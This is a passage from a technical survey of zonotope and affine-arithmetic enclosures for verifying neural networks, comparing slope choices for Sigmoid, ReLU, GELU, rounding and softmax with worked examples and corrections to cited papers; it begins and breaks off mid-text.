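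For the input x = 2ε1 - ε2 on [-3, 3], DeepZ's slope is 0.0452 and the output form is

y = 0.5 + 0.0904ε1 - 0.0452ε2 + 0.3170ε3.

The new symbol ε3 accounts for 70% of the output's total radius. With the chord, it accounts for only 17%, and the rest still depends on the original inputs.

The theorem is correct, but the paper contains two misprints. The formula for the half-width, μ2, lacks the bracket after ½, so only f(u) is halved. As printed, it gives 0.1578 on [-3, 3] instead of 0.3170, and 0.0266 on [-1, 3] instead of 0.2515, so both bands would miss part of the curve. The area formula just before the theorem implies the correct version. The other misprint is a reversed inequality in the footnote that defines "S-shaped", which makes the definition describe curves like x³ that are flattest in the middle. The theorem needs a curve that bends upwards and then downwards, so that it is flattest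 at the ends.

In their introduction, Singh and colleagues state that their enclosures minimise the area in the input-output plane, but they do not mention the condition on the outputs. For Sigmoid and Tanh, the area is minimal only among bands that satisfy this condition. Singh and colleagues did not impose it for ReLU, where they accepted negative outputs. If they had treated Sigmoid the same way, they would have arrived at the minimax slope.

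DeepZ's band is always wider than the chord's. The chord slope is the average of σ' over the interval, so it is larger than DeepZ's slope, which is the smallest value of σ'. Because δ(s) is convex and reaches its minimum at the chord slope or beyond, it decreases from DeepZ's slope to the chord slope. But DeepZ's rule takes very little computation. It requires only the values of σ at the two ends of the interval, because σ'(x) = σ(x)(1 - σ(x)).

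### The three slopes side by side

| input interval | choice | slope | half-width | area | output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-3, 3] | min-range (DeepZ) | 0.0452 | 0.3170 | 3.805 | [0.047, 0.953] |
| [-3, 3] | chord | 0.1509 | 0.0913 | 1.096 | [-0.044, 1.044] |
| [-3, 3] | minimax | 0.1717 | 0.0626 | 0.752 | [-0.078, 1.078] |
| [-1, 3] | min-range (DeepZ) | 0.0452 | 0.2515 | 2.012 | [0.269, 0.953] |
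| [-1, 3] | chord = minimax | 0.1709 | 0.0619 | 0.495 | [0.269, 1.076] |
| [-1, 1] | min-range (DeepZ) | 0.1966 | 0.0344 | 0.138 | [0.269, 0.731] |
| [-1, 1] | chord | 0.2311 | 0.0071 | 0.028 | [0.262, 0.738] |
| [-1, 1] | minimax | 0.2357 | 0.0046 | 0.018 | [0.260, 0.740] |

On [-3, 3], DeepZ's band is about 3.5 times as wide as the chord's and five times as wide as the minimax band, but it is the only one of the three that stays between 0 and 1.

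Neither the chord's band nor DeepZ's contains the other. At x = 3, where the true output is 0.953, the chord's band allows outputs from 0.861 to 1.044, including impossible values above 1, while DeepZ's allows 0.318 to 0.953, including values far too low. Albarghouthi makes the same observation about ReLU, where a parallelogram has a smaller area than the plain box but is "incomparable" with it because the parallelogram includes negative outputs.

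The overshoot becomes serious on wide intervals. On [-10, 10], the chord's outputs run from -0.303 to 1.303 and the minimax band's from -0.479 to 1.479. DeepZ's outputs stay between 0 and 1, but its band has a half-width of 0.4995 and keeps almost none of the output's dependence on the input. Every straight band is poor on an interval this wide, so it is better to avoid such inputs, for example by splitting the input set.

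### What happens on small intervals

Splitting the input interval does not remove DeepZ's disadvantage. All the bands shrink as the interval narrows, but the ratios between their sizes approach fixed values.

DeepZ's half-width can be written as

δ = (a - λ)(u - l) / 2,

which is half the width of the interval times the amount by which DeepZ's slope falls short of the chord's.

Suppose the curve bends only one way on a small interval [m - h, m + h], with second derivative κ at m. After subtracting a straight line, which shifts all the slopes equally, the curve is approximately κ(x - m)²/2. The chord of this parabola is horizontal, and its largest gap from the curve is |κ|h²/2, so a band with the chord's slope has half-width |κ|h²/4. DeepZ uses the slope at the flatter end, which is |κ|h lower than the chord's. Multiplying this difference by h gives DeepZ's half-width, |κ|h², which is 4 times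 the chord's.

Around 0, Sigmoid has no curvature and the parabola disappears. The next term of its series takes over:

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 - x³/48.

On [-h, h], the three choices then work out as follows:

- The chord has slope 1/4 - h²/48. Its residual, apart from a constant, is (h²x - x³)/48, which peaks at x = h/√3. The half-width is h³/(72√3), or about h³/125.
- DeepZ's slope is the slope at the ends, 1/4 - h²/16. It falls short of the chord's by h²/24, which gives a half-width of h³/24.
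- The minimax slope is 1/4 - h²/64. The error reaches its maximum of h³/192 at -h, -h/2, h/2 and h, with alternating signs.

DeepZ's band is therefore 3√3 (about 5.2) times as wide as the chord's and 8 times as wide as the minimax band. The chord's band is about 1.54 times as wide as the minimax band. The ratios of the exact half-widths are already close to these limits at h = 1, where DeepZ's half-width is 4.9 times the chord's and about 7.5 times the minimax value.

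These ratios matter because many neurons in a verified network receive fairly narrow input intervals, especially in the early layers. On such intervals, DeepZ's rule prevents only a tiny overshoot. On [-1, 1], the chord's outputs exceed the true range by only 0.007 at each end, while DeepZ keeps the range exact but makes the error band's half-width 0.027 larger than the chord's.

### Two modes of affine arithmetic

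The choice between the narrowest band and the narrowest output range is older than neural network verification. Stolfi and de Figueiredo recommend the Chebyshev line because it makes the coefficient of the new noise symbol as small as possible. In their example, √x on [0.25, 1.75], a rough line with slope 0.5 gives an error term of 0.15, while the Chebyshev line, with slope 0.5486, gives 0.0466. Much of the difference comes from the rough line's poor placement, since a correctly centred line with slope 0.5 would give an error term of only 0.0625. The Chebyshev line has the same slope as the chord between the endpoints because √x bends only one way.

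INTLAB, a toolbox by S. M. Rump at Hamburg University of Technology, computes guaranteed bounds for general numerical work and lets users switch between "Min-Range" and "Chebyshev" modes. According to its guide, *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, Chebyshev is often, but not always, preferable when a calculation has several steps. For sin(x - x²) with x in [0.5, 0.6], Min-Range gives [0.2377, 0.2475] and Chebyshev gives [0.2377, 0.2499], which is about a quarter wider. The true upper limit is sin(0.25) = 0.2474, so Min-Range is almost exact here.

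Finding the Chebyshev line also takes extra work for sigmoid, because the usual theorem, which gives the chord slope, covers only functions that bend one way. Uewichitrapochana's master's thesis (2012) gives theorems and an algorithm for finding the best line for "signed-symmetric" functions, an exception to that theorem, and applies them to powers and the sine. Uewichitrapochana and Surarerks published the results in 2013, in the paper that PyRAT cites for its Sigmoid enclosure. Sigmoid has this kind of symmetry too, since σ(x) - 1/2 changes sign when x does. Yet the formula that Lemesle and colleagues print uses the chord slope on every interval, including symmetric ones, where a steeper line is better.

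*PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) seeks the parallelogram of smallest area around an activation function. It uses the chord slope, which gives the smallest area for functions that bend in only one direction. It extends the method to Sigmoid by computing two extreme points but keeps the chord slope, so the area is no longer always the smallest.

In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) also state that they aim for the smallest possible half-width, and they use the chord for Tanh. They work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and apply Tanh at every step. They object to DeepZ's rule because an unnecessarily large error term can grow as the analysis moves along the sequence. In their small example, two Tanh neurons have input intervals [-4, 0] and [1, 5]. The chord gives half-widths of 0.2685 and 0.0717, while DeepZ's rule would give 0.4970 and 0.1188.

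Both intervals in that example lie on one side of 0, so the chord is optimal. But on [-1.5, 1.5], the chord's half-width for Tanh is 0.1826, above the minimum of 0.1253. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim that the chord rule minimises the distance between the two lines, without noting this exception. The main experiments in *Cert-RNN* compare its method with POPQORN, which differs in much more than its slopes, so they do not measure how much the change of slope contributes.

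The output forms in the worked example mistakenly omit the constant c, the midpoint between the two bounding lines. The printed range for the second output is [0.9879, 1.3697], which excludes 1.995, the network's output for the unperturbed input. Restoring the constant gives a range of [1.762, 2.143]. The network's label still cannot change, because the first output then lies between -1.536 and 0. Zhang and colleagues include the constant in their version of the formula.

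DeepZ's rule also remains in use. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) uses it for straight-line approximations of Sigmoid and Tanh. It also suggests running several approximations in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error. Under that criterion, the chord would always replace DeepZ's line.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) replaces the line with a higher-degree Chebyshev polynomial and adds a guaranteed bound on the remainder. The resulting set is no longer a zonotope, because its expression contains powers and products of the noise symbols. In one experiment on a sigmoid layer with inputs spanning roughly [-5, 5], the computed output set was visually indistinguishable from the true one, whereas the set from a Taylor polynomial spanned about 100 units along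 each axis.

### Removing the overshoot with plain intervals

The usual remedy for overshoot is to run interval arithmetic alongside the affine forms. This gives each neuron two sound ranges, and the true value lies in their overlap. For Sigmoid on [-3, 3], intersecting the two ranges trims the chord's range of [-0.044, 1.044] to the exact [0.047, 0.953] without widening the band.

INTLAB stores such a range with every affine form, which matters most when a later step is undefined for some of the impossible values. If A lies in [1, 3], its affine form is 2 + ε1, and the affine product A × A has the range [-1, 9]. This range contains zero, so taking the reciprocal could mean dividing by zero. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 9] for the same product, so the reciprocal lies in [1/9, 1]. PyRAT also runs interval arithmetic by default alongside any other method the user selects.

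After the next linear layer, either range can be the tighter one. Suppose two Sigmoid neurons y1 and y2 receive the same input x on [-3, 3], and the chord encloses both:

| next neuron | range from affine forms | range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| y1 - y2 | [-0.183, 0.183] | [-0.905, 0.905] |
| y1 + y2 | [-0.088, 2.088] | [0.095, 1.905] |

The affine forms give a much tighter bound on the difference than the intervals do, because the shared noise symbols cancel. The intervals give the tighter bound on the sum, where nothing cancels and the overshoots add up. Taking the overlap of the two bounds gives the better one in each case. If the next layer applies another activation function, the trimmed range serves as its input interval, and a shorter input interval usually gives a narrower band.

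The affine form, though, keeps the same slope and the same coefficient on the new noise symbol, so it still contains the impossible values. A later layer can benefit only through the separately stored intervals, which widen quickly because they ignore the links between neurons.

Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit on recurrent networks that classify movie reviews. Their method, InterZono, intersects the chord's parallelogram with a box at every activation function. (Their printed formula for the box has l and u where it should have tanh(l) and tanh(u).) They counted the reviews whose labels they could prove stay correct under small changes to the numerical codes of all the words. For an LSTM, a recurrent network with several Sigmoid and Tanh gates, the share rose from 6.80% with zonotopes alone to 14.81%, and the running time stayed at about 74 seconds. For a GRU of the same size, which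 has fewer gates, it rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's larger number of nonlinear operations, since the box can narrow the range at each one.

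## Enclosing ReLU, GELU, rounding steps and attention

Networks also contain functions with corners, jumps, or several inputs. For a function of one input, we still choose a slope s and find the largest and smallest values of the residual f(x) - sx, which determine the band. Methods differ in how they find these two values, and how narrow the band can get depends on the function.

### ReLU

ReLU needs no error term when the input interval [l, u] lies on one side of 0, because the output is exactly y = x if l ≥ 0 and exactly y = 0 if u ≤ 0.

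If the interval crosses 0, take a slope s between 0 and 1. The residual falls from -sl at the left end to 0 at x = 0, then rises to (1 - s)u at the right end. The lower edge of the band is therefore y = sx, and the upper edge must clear whichever end is higher. Singh and colleagues sort the possible bands, which are parallelograms on the graph, into two families:

- For slopes from 0 to u/(u - l), the upper edge passes through (u, u). The area is (1 - s)u(u - l), which shrinks as the slope grows.
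- For slopes from u/(u - l) to 1, the upper edge passes through (l, 0). The area is -sl(u - l), which grows with the slope.

The families meet at s = u/(u - l), so this slope gives the smallest area in both. It is the slope of the chord, as expected for a function that bends only one way. Both ends then have the residual -ul/(u - l), and half of that is both c and the half-width:

y = (u/(u - l)) x + δ + δ εnew, with δ = -ul / (2(u - l)).

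For x = 1 + 1.5ε1 + 0.5ε2, whose interval is [-1, 3], the slope is 0.75 and the half-width is 0.375. The output is

y = 1.125 + 1.125ε1 + 0.375ε2 + 0.375ε3,

with the range [-0.75, 3]. The lower edge, 0.75x, goes below 0 although ReLU never does. A band whose outputs ran exactly from 0 to 3 would have to be flat, because ReLU itself is flat to the left of 0, and its half-width would be 1.5, four times as large. Extra constraints on the noise symbols can cut off the negative part, but they make the bounds slower to compute.

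A ReLU neuron adds a noise symbol only if its interval crosses 0, whereas almost every Sigmoid neuron adds one. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ slowed down on larger perturbations because the intervals of more ReLU neurons then crossed 0.

Max pooling reduces to ReLU through the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a - b) + b, which Lemesle and colleagues use in PyRAT. It replaces an older version, ReLU(a - b) + ReLU(b) - ReLU(-b). The last two terms always add up to b, but a zonotope encloses them separately. For b in [-1, 1], this yields b + 0.25ε2 - 0.25ε3, which can differ from the exact value b by up to 0.5.

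### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU and are common in language models. GELU(x) is x times Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SiLU(x) is x times Sigmoid(x). Both approach 0 far to the left and x far to the right, but they dip below 0 in between. GELU's lowest value is -0.170, at x = -0.752, and SiLU's is -0.278, at x = -1.278. The interval rule [f(l), f(u)] therefore fails for them. On [-1, 3], it gives GELU a lower bound of -0.159, which is too high.

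No simple formula gives the points where these curves are parallel to a chosen line, so a program has to search for them. It must find all of them, because missing one can make the band too narrow. GELU's derivative is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density, φ(x) = e^(-x²/2)/√(2π). The second derivative, φ(x)(2 - x²), changes sign only at ±√2, so the derivative falls from 0 to -0.129 on the left, rises to 1.129 between -√2 and √2, and falls back towards 1 on the right. Each of these three stretches contains at most one point with a given slope, which bisection can find. For slopes from 0 to 1, the only such point is in the middle stretch. SiLU's derivative has the same shape, with turning points at ±2.399 and values between -0.100 and 1.100.

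On [-1, 3], the chord gives these bands:

| function | slope | extreme point inside | c | half-width | output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.7500 | 0 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 | [-0.750, 3.000] |
| GELU | 0.7887 | 0.379 | 0.2883 | 0.3417 | [-0.842, 2.996] |
| SiLU | 0.7817 | 0.597 | 0.2156 | 0.2972 | [-0.863, 2.858] |

Bisection stops slightly off the true extreme point, so the computed band is slightly too narrow and needs a small added margin. The residual has zero slope at the extreme point, so evaluating it within distance h of that point gives an error of at most Kh²/2, where K bounds the size of the second derivative. K = 0.8 works for GELU and K = 0.5 for SiLU. With h = 0.001, the margin for GELU is 0.0000004.

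Some networks compute GELU with an approximate formula based on Tanh. It differs from the exact function by almost 0.0005 near x = 2.7, so the program has to enclose the version the network uses.

### Sampling with a derivative bound

It is also possible to avoid solving for the extreme points. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* evaluates the residual on an evenly spaced grid and uses limits on its derivative to bound the values in between. Sigmoid's derivative lies between 0 and 0.25, and Tanh's between 0 and 1. For Sigmoid and a line of slope s, the residual's derivative lies between -s and 0.25 - s, so its size is at most M, the larger of |s| and |0.25 - s|. For a tolerance τ, the method is:

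1. Place grid points across [l, u], including both ends, at most τ/M apart.
2. Find the largest and smallest residuals on the grid.
3. Add τ to the largest and subtract τ from the smallest.

The residual cannot change by more than τ between neighbouring grid points, so the result is sound. The paper uses τ = 0.001. For Sigmoid on [-3, 3] with the chord slope, this requires about 900 points and gives a half-width of at most 0.0923. The exact formula gives 0.0913 from two points, so sampling makes little sense for a straight line through Sigmoid. The paper needs sampling because it mainly fits parabolas, whose slope varies over the interval. The printed spacing rule is wrong for parabolas because it subtracts the largest slope from 0.25 instead of the smallest, but this doesn't affect straight lines, where the two are equal.

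The margin is also larger than necessary, because every point is within half a step of a grid point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* uses half a step when it bounds the high derivatives of 1/(1 + x²) in this way.

For GELU, the derivative limits must be -0.129 and 1.129, because the ReLU limits of 0 and 1 would be unsound. On [-1, 3], the chord slope of 0.7887 gives M = 0.918, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes almost 3,700 points. A bound K on the second derivative allows a much coarser grid. The residual has zero derivative at any extreme point inside the interval, so its value at the nearest grid point, at most half a grid step h away, differs from the extreme value by at most Kh²/8. With K = 0.8 and h = 0.1, the error bound is again 0.001, with only 41 points.

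### Rounding

Some networks round numbers to integers between layers. Each jump in this step function sets a minimum width for the band. Inputs just before and just after a jump are nearly equal, but their outputs differ by the jump's height J. The band must contain both outputs, so its half-width is at least J/2. Narrowing the input interval lowers this minimum only if the interval no longer contains the jump.

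Rounding to whole numbers has J = 1, so the half-width cannot be below 0.5 if the interval contains a jump. A line of slope 1 achieves this minimum for the usual kinds of rounding, but the line's height depends on the kind:

| rounding | where the output lies | enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| to nearest | x - 0.5 to x + 0.5 | x + 0.5ε |
| down (Floor) | x - 1 to x | x - 0.5 + 0.5ε |
| up (Ceil) | x to x + 1 | x + 0.5 + 0.5ε |

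Lemesle and colleagues give two inconsistent forms of PyRAT's enclosure for the Cast operation, which changes a number's data type. The formula, x + 0.5ε, is correct for rounding to nearest, but the coefficients listed beside it raise the centre by 0.5, which is correct for rounding up. They describe the enclosure as an abstraction of the floor function, but neither form is sound for floor. Floor turns 2.9 into 2, which is outside both the formula's range of 2.4 to 3.4 and the list's range of 2.9 to 3.9.

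Converting a float to an integer in C or Python drops the fractional part, which rounds positive numbers down and negative numbers up. On an interval that extends far to both sides of 0, an enclosure around a line of slope 1 therefore needs a half-width of 1.

Debbas and colleagues treat rounding in quantized networks, which store their numbers as small integers to save memory and time. After each hidden layer, such a network rounds every value to the nearest integer and then clamps it, replacing negative results by 0 and anything above a ceiling C by C. Enclosing the two operations one after the other costs two noise symbols per neuron. Debbas and colleagues enclose them together with one. They distinguish six cases, according to where l and u lie relative to -0.5 and C + 0.5:

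- If the whole interval is at or below -0.5, or at or above C + 0.5, the output is a constant (two cases).
- If the interval lies between the two thresholds, it needs only the rounding enclosure x + 0.5ε, or no error term if every value rounds to the same integer.
- If the interval crosses one threshold or both, the slope and height depend on the steps that touch the edges of the band (three cases).

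The interval [-1, 3] with a high ceiling crosses only the lower threshold. The largest output is r = 3, and the upper edge passes through (l, 0) and the start of the top step, (r - 0.5, r). Its slope is r/(r - l - 0.5) = 3/3.5 = 0.857. The lower edge passes through (0.5, 0), the end of the step at height 0. This gives

y = 0.857x + 0.214 + 0.643ε.

Enclosing rounding and ReLU separately gives a wider band than enclosing them together. Rounding first gives x + 0.5ε, with the range [-1.5, 3.5]. The ReLU enclosure over that range has slope 0.7 and half-width 0.525, so the two error terms add up to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.525 = 0.875. Debbas and colleagues prove that their joint band is the narrowest possible in every case.

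One test used zonotopes to bound how far quantization can move a network's outputs, on ten of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with 6, 8 or 10 bits per number. Zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds per problem, compared with 564 for the symbolic method of an existing tool, QEBVerif. The zonotope bounds were tighter for the smallest input sets, with an average width of 2.3 against 8.5, but much looser for the largest, at 1,108 against 435. On the second-largest input sets, the zonotope bounds varied by less than 0.3% with the number of bits. Real quantization error should fall with more bits, so those bounds mostly reflect the looseness of the enclosures.

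### JumpReLU

JumpReLU has both a sloping part and a jump. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as x when x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It matters for interpretability because, as Ladner and Althoff note, the Gemma Scope stand-ins for parts of Google's Gemma models use it. The output is exact if the whole interval is above θ or at most θ. Otherwise, for θ > 0, the residual has its lowest value, -sθ, just before the jump, and the narrowest band depends on l:

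- If l < 0, the slope is u/(u - l) and the half-width is u(θ - l) / (2(u - l)).
- If l ≥ 0, the slope is 1 and the half-width is θ/2.

Setting θ = 0 in the formula for l < 0 gives the ReLU band. With θ = 1 and the interval [-1, 3], the slope is still 0.75, but the half-width is 0.75, twice that of ReLU. On [0.99, 1.01], ReLU is exact, while JumpReLU still has a half-width of 0.5. An input set that leaves many neurons close to their thresholds therefore gives loose bounds, no matter how small the set is.

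### Products

A product of two affine forms has no single input interval, but it can be multiplied out. In the example of Stolfi and de Figueiredo, (30 - 4ε1 + 2ε2)(20 + 3ε1 + ε3), the quick bound of 24 on the leftover gives the range [496, 704]. Multiplying out the leftover as well allows a tighter bound:

(-4ε1 + 2ε2)(3ε1 + ε3) = -12ε1² + 6ε1ε2 - 4ε1ε3 + 2ε2ε3.

The first term lies in [-12, 0], because ε1² is never negative, and the other three add at most 12 either way, so the leftover lies in [-24, 12]. The middle of that interval is -6, which moves the product's centre from 600 to 594 and gives

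594 + 10ε1 + 40ε2 + 30ε3 + 18ε4,

with the range [496, 692]. With n noise symbols, though, there are about n²/2 terms to check, whereas the quick bound needs only two sums.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the true range as [528, 675], but the lower end should be 512, since setting all three symbols to -1 gives 32 × 16 = 512. The quick bound is therefore 1.28 times as wide as the true range, not 1.42 times as they state.

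Many verifiers bound products with planes instead. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual pair. If x lies in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], then (x - lx)(y - ly) and (x - lx)(uy - y) cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives

ly x + lx y - lx ly ≤ xy ≤ uy x + lx y - lx uy.

In the example, x lies in [24, 36] and y in [16, 24]. Substituting the affine forms into the planes gives the range [512, 720], so the lower bound is exact but the upper bound is looser than before. The two planes are not parallel, so they do not fit directly into a zonotope, which needs the same coefficients on both edges. A program can intersect this range with the earlier one to get [512, 692].

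### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on products in their attention layers. For each word (more exactly, each token), the layer computes a score for every word it can draw on, as the dot product of two vectors. Softmax turns the scores s1, ..., sK into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_K)).

The layer then multiplies another set of vectors by these weights and adds the results. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so both contain noise symbols.

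*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a zonotope method for these layers. DeepT adds noise symbols with a joint limit, for example that their squares add up to at most 1. These symbols suit perturbations limited by total size instead of coordinate by coordinate. For a dot product, DeepT multiplies out the terms, keeps the affine part and bounds the rest, as in the example above.

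For softmax, it divides the numerator and denominator by e^(s_i), which leaves

softmax_i = 1 / (e^(s_1 - s_i) + ... + e^(s_K - s_i)).

The subtractions in the softmax are exact, and shared noise cancels in them. Each exponential and the reciprocal of their sum add an error band. The reciprocal requires a positive sum, which restricts the slope of the exponentials' bands. If the lower edge of an exponential's band touches the curve at t, it stays positive on the whole interval only if t < l + 1, where l is the interval's lower end. On [-2, 2], the band with the chord's slope touches at t = 0.595, and its lower edge falls to -2.89. Keeping the edge positive requires a slope below e^(-1) = 0.368, which almost doubles the band's half-width, from 1.51 to 2.96.

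DeepT certified perturbations on average 28 times as large as the best earlier method could. Bonaert and colleagues also used it to certify long word sequences against an attacker who may replace every word with a synonym. Checking all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Computing softmax through exponentials still gives loose bounds when the score range is wide. For two scores whose difference ranges from -2 to 2, the slope limit for the exponential and the chord for the reciprocal give a combined error of about 0.49, compared with a half-width of 0.38 for plain intervals. But softmax of two scores equals Sigmoid(s1 - s2), which the chord encloses with a half-width of 0.041.

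*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions* extends this idea to more scores. For three scores, let d1 and d2 be the differences between the two competing scores and s_i. Then

softmax_i = Sigmoid(-(d1 + softplus(d2 - d1))),

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x). No step divides by an uncertain quantity, so nothing fails if a range becomes wide. In a test with scores centred on 1.5, 0 and -1, the highest score really stays highest as long as no score moves by 0.75 or more. Intervals proved this for movements up to 0.456, and straight-line enclosures up to 0.576 or 0.614, depending on how the method chose the line. Polynomials of degree 4 reached only 0.622, so the choice of line mattered more here than the added curvature.

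*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) takes an interval for each score and computes the exact minimum of a weighted sum c1 softmax_1 + ... + cK softmax_K, instead of enclosing softmax on its own. Raising one score moves the sum towards that score's coefficient, so at the minimum, scores with coefficients above the minimum value are at their lower ends and scores with coefficients below it are at their upper ends. Once the coefficients are sorted, at most K + 1 of the 2^K corners need checking. In small attention experiments, this took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.8 to 19.2 seconds for one linear relaxation. The result is exact only for independent intervals, because the method ignores any noise the scores share.

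In the recent paper *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues improve the bounds on dot products with two families of linear bounds that have adjustable parameters. One family consists of tangents to quadratic bounds on a product, so the program can choose the tangent that suits the property being proved.

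## Carrying the error through a network

To analyse a whole layer, a program encloses each neuron separately and collects the results in one matrix. The next linear layer mixes the new noise symbols with the old ones, so the error from one neuron can grow, shrink or partly cancel before it reaches the output.

### One layer in matrix form

Let the zonotope before the layer have centre c and generator matrix G, with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. A linear layer with weights W and constants b, followed by an activation function, takes five steps:

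1. Apply the linear layer. The centre becomes Wc + b and the generator matrix becomes WG.
2. Read off the input intervals. The absolute values in a neuron's row of WG add up to a radius r, and its input interval extends r to either side of its entry in Wc + b.
3. Choose a slope s for each neuron and compute the constant t and half-width δ of its error band. (For a single neuron, the constant t was called c.)
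4. Multiply each neuron's row and centre by its slope, then add its t to the centre.
5. Append one new column per neuron, with the neuron's δ in its own row and zeros elsewhere.

If S and D are the diagonal matrices of slopes and half-widths, the new zonotope has centre S(Wc + b) + t and generator matrix

[SWG, D].

The block D is diagonal because each new symbol at first affects only one neuron. In the next layer, multiplying by W spreads the symbol over many neurons. The program repeats the five steps for each layer, except that a final linear layer without an activation function needs only the first step.

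Computing the product WG takes most of the time. With q noise symbols, it takes about q times as much computation as running the layer on a single input, and q grows with every activation layer.

Trapiello and colleagues store the columns in two matrices, G for the input symbols and E for the symbols that activation functions have added. Each layer replaces G by SWG and E by [SWE, D]. (Their printed formula for the first layer has the constants t instead of the slopes, which must be a mistake, since the later layers use the slopes.) A half-width δ from an early layer therefore reaches the output multiplied by all the later weights and slopes. Sigmoid's slopes are at most 1/4, so each later Sigmoid layer shrinks earlier errors unless its weights are large enough to compensate.

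The program must also track which symbol each column belongs to. This matters when two branches of a network meet, as in a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Albarghouthi suggests treating every future symbol as present from the start with coefficient 0, so that all matrices have the same columns. Trapiello and colleagues label the columns instead. In their example, x and v both lie in [-1, 1], and the program computes v - x, then v - (v - x). The second result equals x, so its range is [-1, 1], and labelled columns give exactly this range. A program that keeps only the range of the first result, [-2, 2], gets [-3, 3] for the second.

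### A network with two Sigmoid neurons

A network with two inputs and two Sigmoid neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, each between -1 and 1, and the neurons receive

h1 = 2x1 + x2 and h2 = 2x1 - x2.

Both rows of coefficients have absolute values adding up to 3, so both input intervals are [-3, 3]. With the chord, both neurons have slope 0.1509, constant 0.5 and half-width 0.0913. After the Sigmoid layer, the zonotope is:

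| | centre | ε1 | ε2 | ε3 | ε4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.3017 | 0.1509 | 0.0913 | 0 |
| y2 | 0.5 | 0.3017 | -0.1509 | 0 | 0.0913 |

Suppose the output layer computes the difference. Subtracting the second row from the first gives

y1 - y2 = 0.3017ε2 + 0.0913ε3 - 0.0913ε4.

The ε1 terms cancel because x1 shifts both neurons equally, which leaves a range of ±0.4843. Interval arithmetic cannot use this cancellation and gives ±0.9051.

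The exact range is ±0.4621. For x2 = 1, the difference is the rise of the Sigmoid curve over an interval of length 2 centred on 2x1. The curve is steepest at 0, so the rise is greatest when x1 = 0, where it equals σ(1) - σ(-1) = 0.4621.

If the output layer computes the sum, the ε2 terms cancel instead:

y1 + y2 = 1 + 0.6034ε1 + 0.0913ε3 + 0.0913ε4.

This lies within 0.7860 of 1. The true sum stays within 0.7616 of 1 and reaches that distance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both neurons return σ(2).

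Repeating the calculation with other slopes gives the following bounds. Each bound is the greatest distance from the centre, which is 0 for the difference, 1 for the sum and 0.5 for y1 alone.

| choice | slope | half-width | y1 - y2 | y1 + y2 | y1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact range | | | 0.4621 | 0.7616 | 0.4526 |
| minimax | 0.1717 | 0.0626 | 0.4688 | 0.8122 | 0.5778 |
| chord | 0.1509 | 0.0913 | 0.4843 | 0.7860 | 0.5439 |
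| min-range (DeepZ) | 0.0452 | 0.3170 | 0.7244 | 0.8148 | 0.4526 |
| intervals | 0 | 0.4526 | 0.9051 | 0.9051 | 0.4526 |

### The narrowest band need not give the tightest output

In the table, the minimax slope gives the tightest bound on the difference, the chord on the sum, and the min-range slope on a single neuron, where it ties with plain intervals. For the sum, the minimax slope's bound is barely tighter than DeepZ's, even though its error band is only a fifth as wide.

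The reason is that a steeper slope narrows the band but also magnifies the input symbols. Suppose both neurons use the slope s, and the output is w1 y1 + w2 y2. Its radius is

A s + B δ(s),

where A is the radius of w1 h1 + w2 h2, B is |w1| + |w2|, and δ(s) is the half-width for slope s. If most of the input symbols cancel, A is small and a steep slope costs little. If they reinforce each other, a flatter slope can be worth its wider band.

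For these neurons, we can find the best slope exactly. Below the minimax slope, raising s slightly reduces δ by x+ times the increase, where x+ is the positive extreme point. The first term of the radius grows by A per unit of s and the second falls by B x+, so the radius stops shrinking when x+ = A/B.

- For y1 alone, A/B = 3, which is the end of the interval. The curve's slope there is 0.0452, DeepZ's choice.
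- For the sum, h1 + h2 = 4x1, so A/B = 4/2 = 2. The curve's slope at 2 is 0.1050, which gives a half-width of 0.1708 and a radius of 4 × 0.1050 + 2 × 0.1708 = 0.7616. This is the exact answer, and none of the standard choices finds it.
- For the difference, h1 - h2 = 2x2, so A/B = 1. The extreme point never gets that low, because it is still at 1.264 when the slope reaches the minimax value, and steeper slopes widen the band again. The minimax slope is therefore the best.

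Trapiello and colleagues recommend minimising the new symbol's coefficient, though they wrongly state that DeepZ's slope does this for Sigmoid and Tanh. Minimising the coefficient is a sensible default when it is unclear how later layers will combine the neurons. If the property to be proved is known, the program can adjust the slopes to it, or run the analysis with several slopes and keep the tightest bound for each output.

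### Checking a property

Many properties limit a weighted sum of the outputs, such as y1 - y2 ≤ 0.48. To check one, the program treats the weighted sum as one more linear layer, computes its affine form and compares the upper bound with the limit. This bound is the true maximum over the zonotope, because each noise symbol can take its worst value independently of the others.

In the two-neuron network, the minimax slope proves y1 - y2 ≤ 0.48, while the chord and DeepZ's slope leave it undecided. Of the three, only the chord proves y1 + y2 ≤ 1.8.

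Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the same step in PyRAT with the property y0 ≤ y1, where the analysis has produced

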